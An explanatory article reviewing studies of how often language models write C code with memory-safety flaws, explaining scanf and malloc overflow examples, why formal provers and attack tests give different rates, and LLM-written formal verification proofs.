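Tihanyi and colleagues call 62% a minimum because some of the programs without a verdict may also be flawed. The rate ranged from 51% for Llama 2 13B to 67% for Gemma 7B. All nine models are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

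The most common finding, at 38%, was the use of a pointer that could be null. Buffer overflows in calls to `scanf`, a function that reads typed input, were second at 28%. The call `scanf("%s", name)` copies a word of any length into `name`. Writing `"%15s"` instead limits the word to 15 characters, which fits a 16-byte buffer.

But the `scanf` figure probably includes false alarms. The study's opening example is a GPT-4 program that adds two numbers, and ESBMC reported a buffer overflow for each of the two `scanf` calls that read them. The revised version of the program, which Tihanyi and colleagues say has the same flaws, uses `scanf("%d", &number1)`. This call stores one integer in a variable the size of one integer, so it cannot write past the end. Tihanyi and colleagues do not report how many of their 214,255 `scanf` findings come from calls like this.

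### Broken by Default: a billion-item array

A more recent study, *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), reports similarly high rates. The researchers gave seven models 500 prompts each, 100 in each of five categories. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not more capable ones such as Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. COBALT, a checker made by the company the researchers founded, found flaws in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate was 67% for memory allocation prompts and 87% for integer arithmetic prompts.

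All seven models wrote lines like this one, which reserves memory for `n` integers of four bytes each:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Suppose `n` is 1,073,741,825 and the computer stores sizes in 32 bits. The largest size it can represent is 4,294,967,295, and anything larger wraps round:

1,073,741,825 × 4 = 4,294,967,300

4,294,967,300 − 4,294,967,296 = 4

The program reserves four bytes, enough for one integer. If it then fills the array, the second integer is already out of bounds. A check placed before the allocation prevents this:

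```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
```

`SIZE_MAX` is the largest size the computer can represent. With 32-bit sizes, the check rejects any count above 1,073,741,823.

Most current desktop computers and servers use 64-bit sizes, so the multiplication doesn't wrap and the same line tries to allocate 4,294,967,300 bytes, about 4 gigabytes. The allocation either succeeds, with room for every integer, or fails and returns a null pointer. If `n` is an ordinary 32-bit integer, no positive value makes the multiplication wrap. The flaw is therefore a serious concern for small embedded devices and older systems, but much less so elsewhere.

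COBALT first looks for a suspicious pattern and then uses a solver to check whether the arithmetic can wrap. In this case, the solver treats `n` as a free 32-bit number, so it will always find a value that makes the multiplication wrap. This proves that the multiplication can wrap, but not that anyone could make the program use such a value. The solver confirmed 1,055 of the flawed programs this way, about 30% of all programs tested. The remaining findings are pattern matches.

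Blain and Noiseux also ran seven selected cases and reproduced a fault in six, four of which involved memory. According to the error report, one of those four was a crash caused by the program requesting too much memory, not a buffer overflow.

Three smaller experiments used an earlier set of 50 prompts and five models. Telling the models to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow lowered the share of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, with almost no change for memory allocation. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, by contrast, a general security instruction substantially improved the web backends that three newer agents wrote from scratch.

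In the second experiment, six established analysers, including CodeQL, together flagged only two of the 90 programs whose flaws the solver had confirmed. They flagged both for calling `strcat`, not for the overflow. Blain and Noiseux take this as evidence that other tools cannot detect the flaw. The low count may partly reflect the 32-bit assumption, since an analyser that assumes 64-bit sizes is less likely to report the overflow.

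In the third, the models reviewed their own flawed programs and recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models know about these flaws but don't apply the knowledge when writing code. That would help security alignment, which would then have to change a habit rather than teach a new skill. But they report no reviews of safe programs. When Dai and colleagues used language models as judges, the models flagged nearly every program, safe or not.

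### Why provers and attack tests disagree

Four models appear in both *Broken by Default* and the study by Cannavale and colleagues: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. Three of them had an integer-overflow rate of zero on CWEval. In *Broken by Default*, the average rate for integer arithmetic across all seven models was 87%. The studies used different prompts and different criteria for what counted as a flaw. The table shows how both sets of criteria apply to four short pieces of C code.

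| Code | What a prover reports | What has to happen for it to fail | Would a typical attack test detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scanf("%s", name)` with a 16-byte buffer | Buffer overflow | Someone types 16 or more letters | Yes, with a long enough name |
| `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` with no limit on `n` | Integer overflow | `n` exceeds a billion on a 32-bit system | Only if the test uses such a number on such a system |
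| `int *p = malloc(40); p[0] = 1;` | Null pointer | The computer cannot supply 40 bytes | Almost never |
| `scanf("%d", &number)` | Buffer overflow, according to ESBMC | No input makes it overflow | No |

A prover counts a flaw if any input or condition could trigger it, however unlikely, while an attack test counts only failures on the inputs its author chose. The prover's results also depend on its model of the computer and the library functions, which can be wrong.

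The two kinds of study also count different programs. The conditional vulnerability rate on CWEval excludes programs that do not work, while Tihanyi and colleagues counted every program that compiled, whether or not it did what the prompt asked. Their programs averaged 86 lines, which gives more opportunities for a mistake than a single function does. They found about four flaws in each vulnerable program, but counted a program as vulnerable if it had even one.

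For these reasons, the true rate of exploitable memory errors may not lie between the two sets of results. Attack tests are the safer choice for comparing a model before and after security training, because a model could remove thousands of prover findings just by checking the result of every `malloc`. Those checks are good practice, but they don't stop a copy from overflowing its buffer.

### Proofs for finished code

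Provers can also check an individual program before anyone relies on it. This can make code safer without retraining the model that wrote it. Formal verification has traditionally been too slow for most software. For example, experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

"LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with a partner company, Theorem, in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A computer can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

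Some of the proofs show only that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A larger input could still cause an error, as in bounded model checking.

A proof of memory safety also does not show that a program does its job. Tihanyi and colleagues say that some of the 8.27% of programs that passed their check may have no buffer overflows only because they never take user input.
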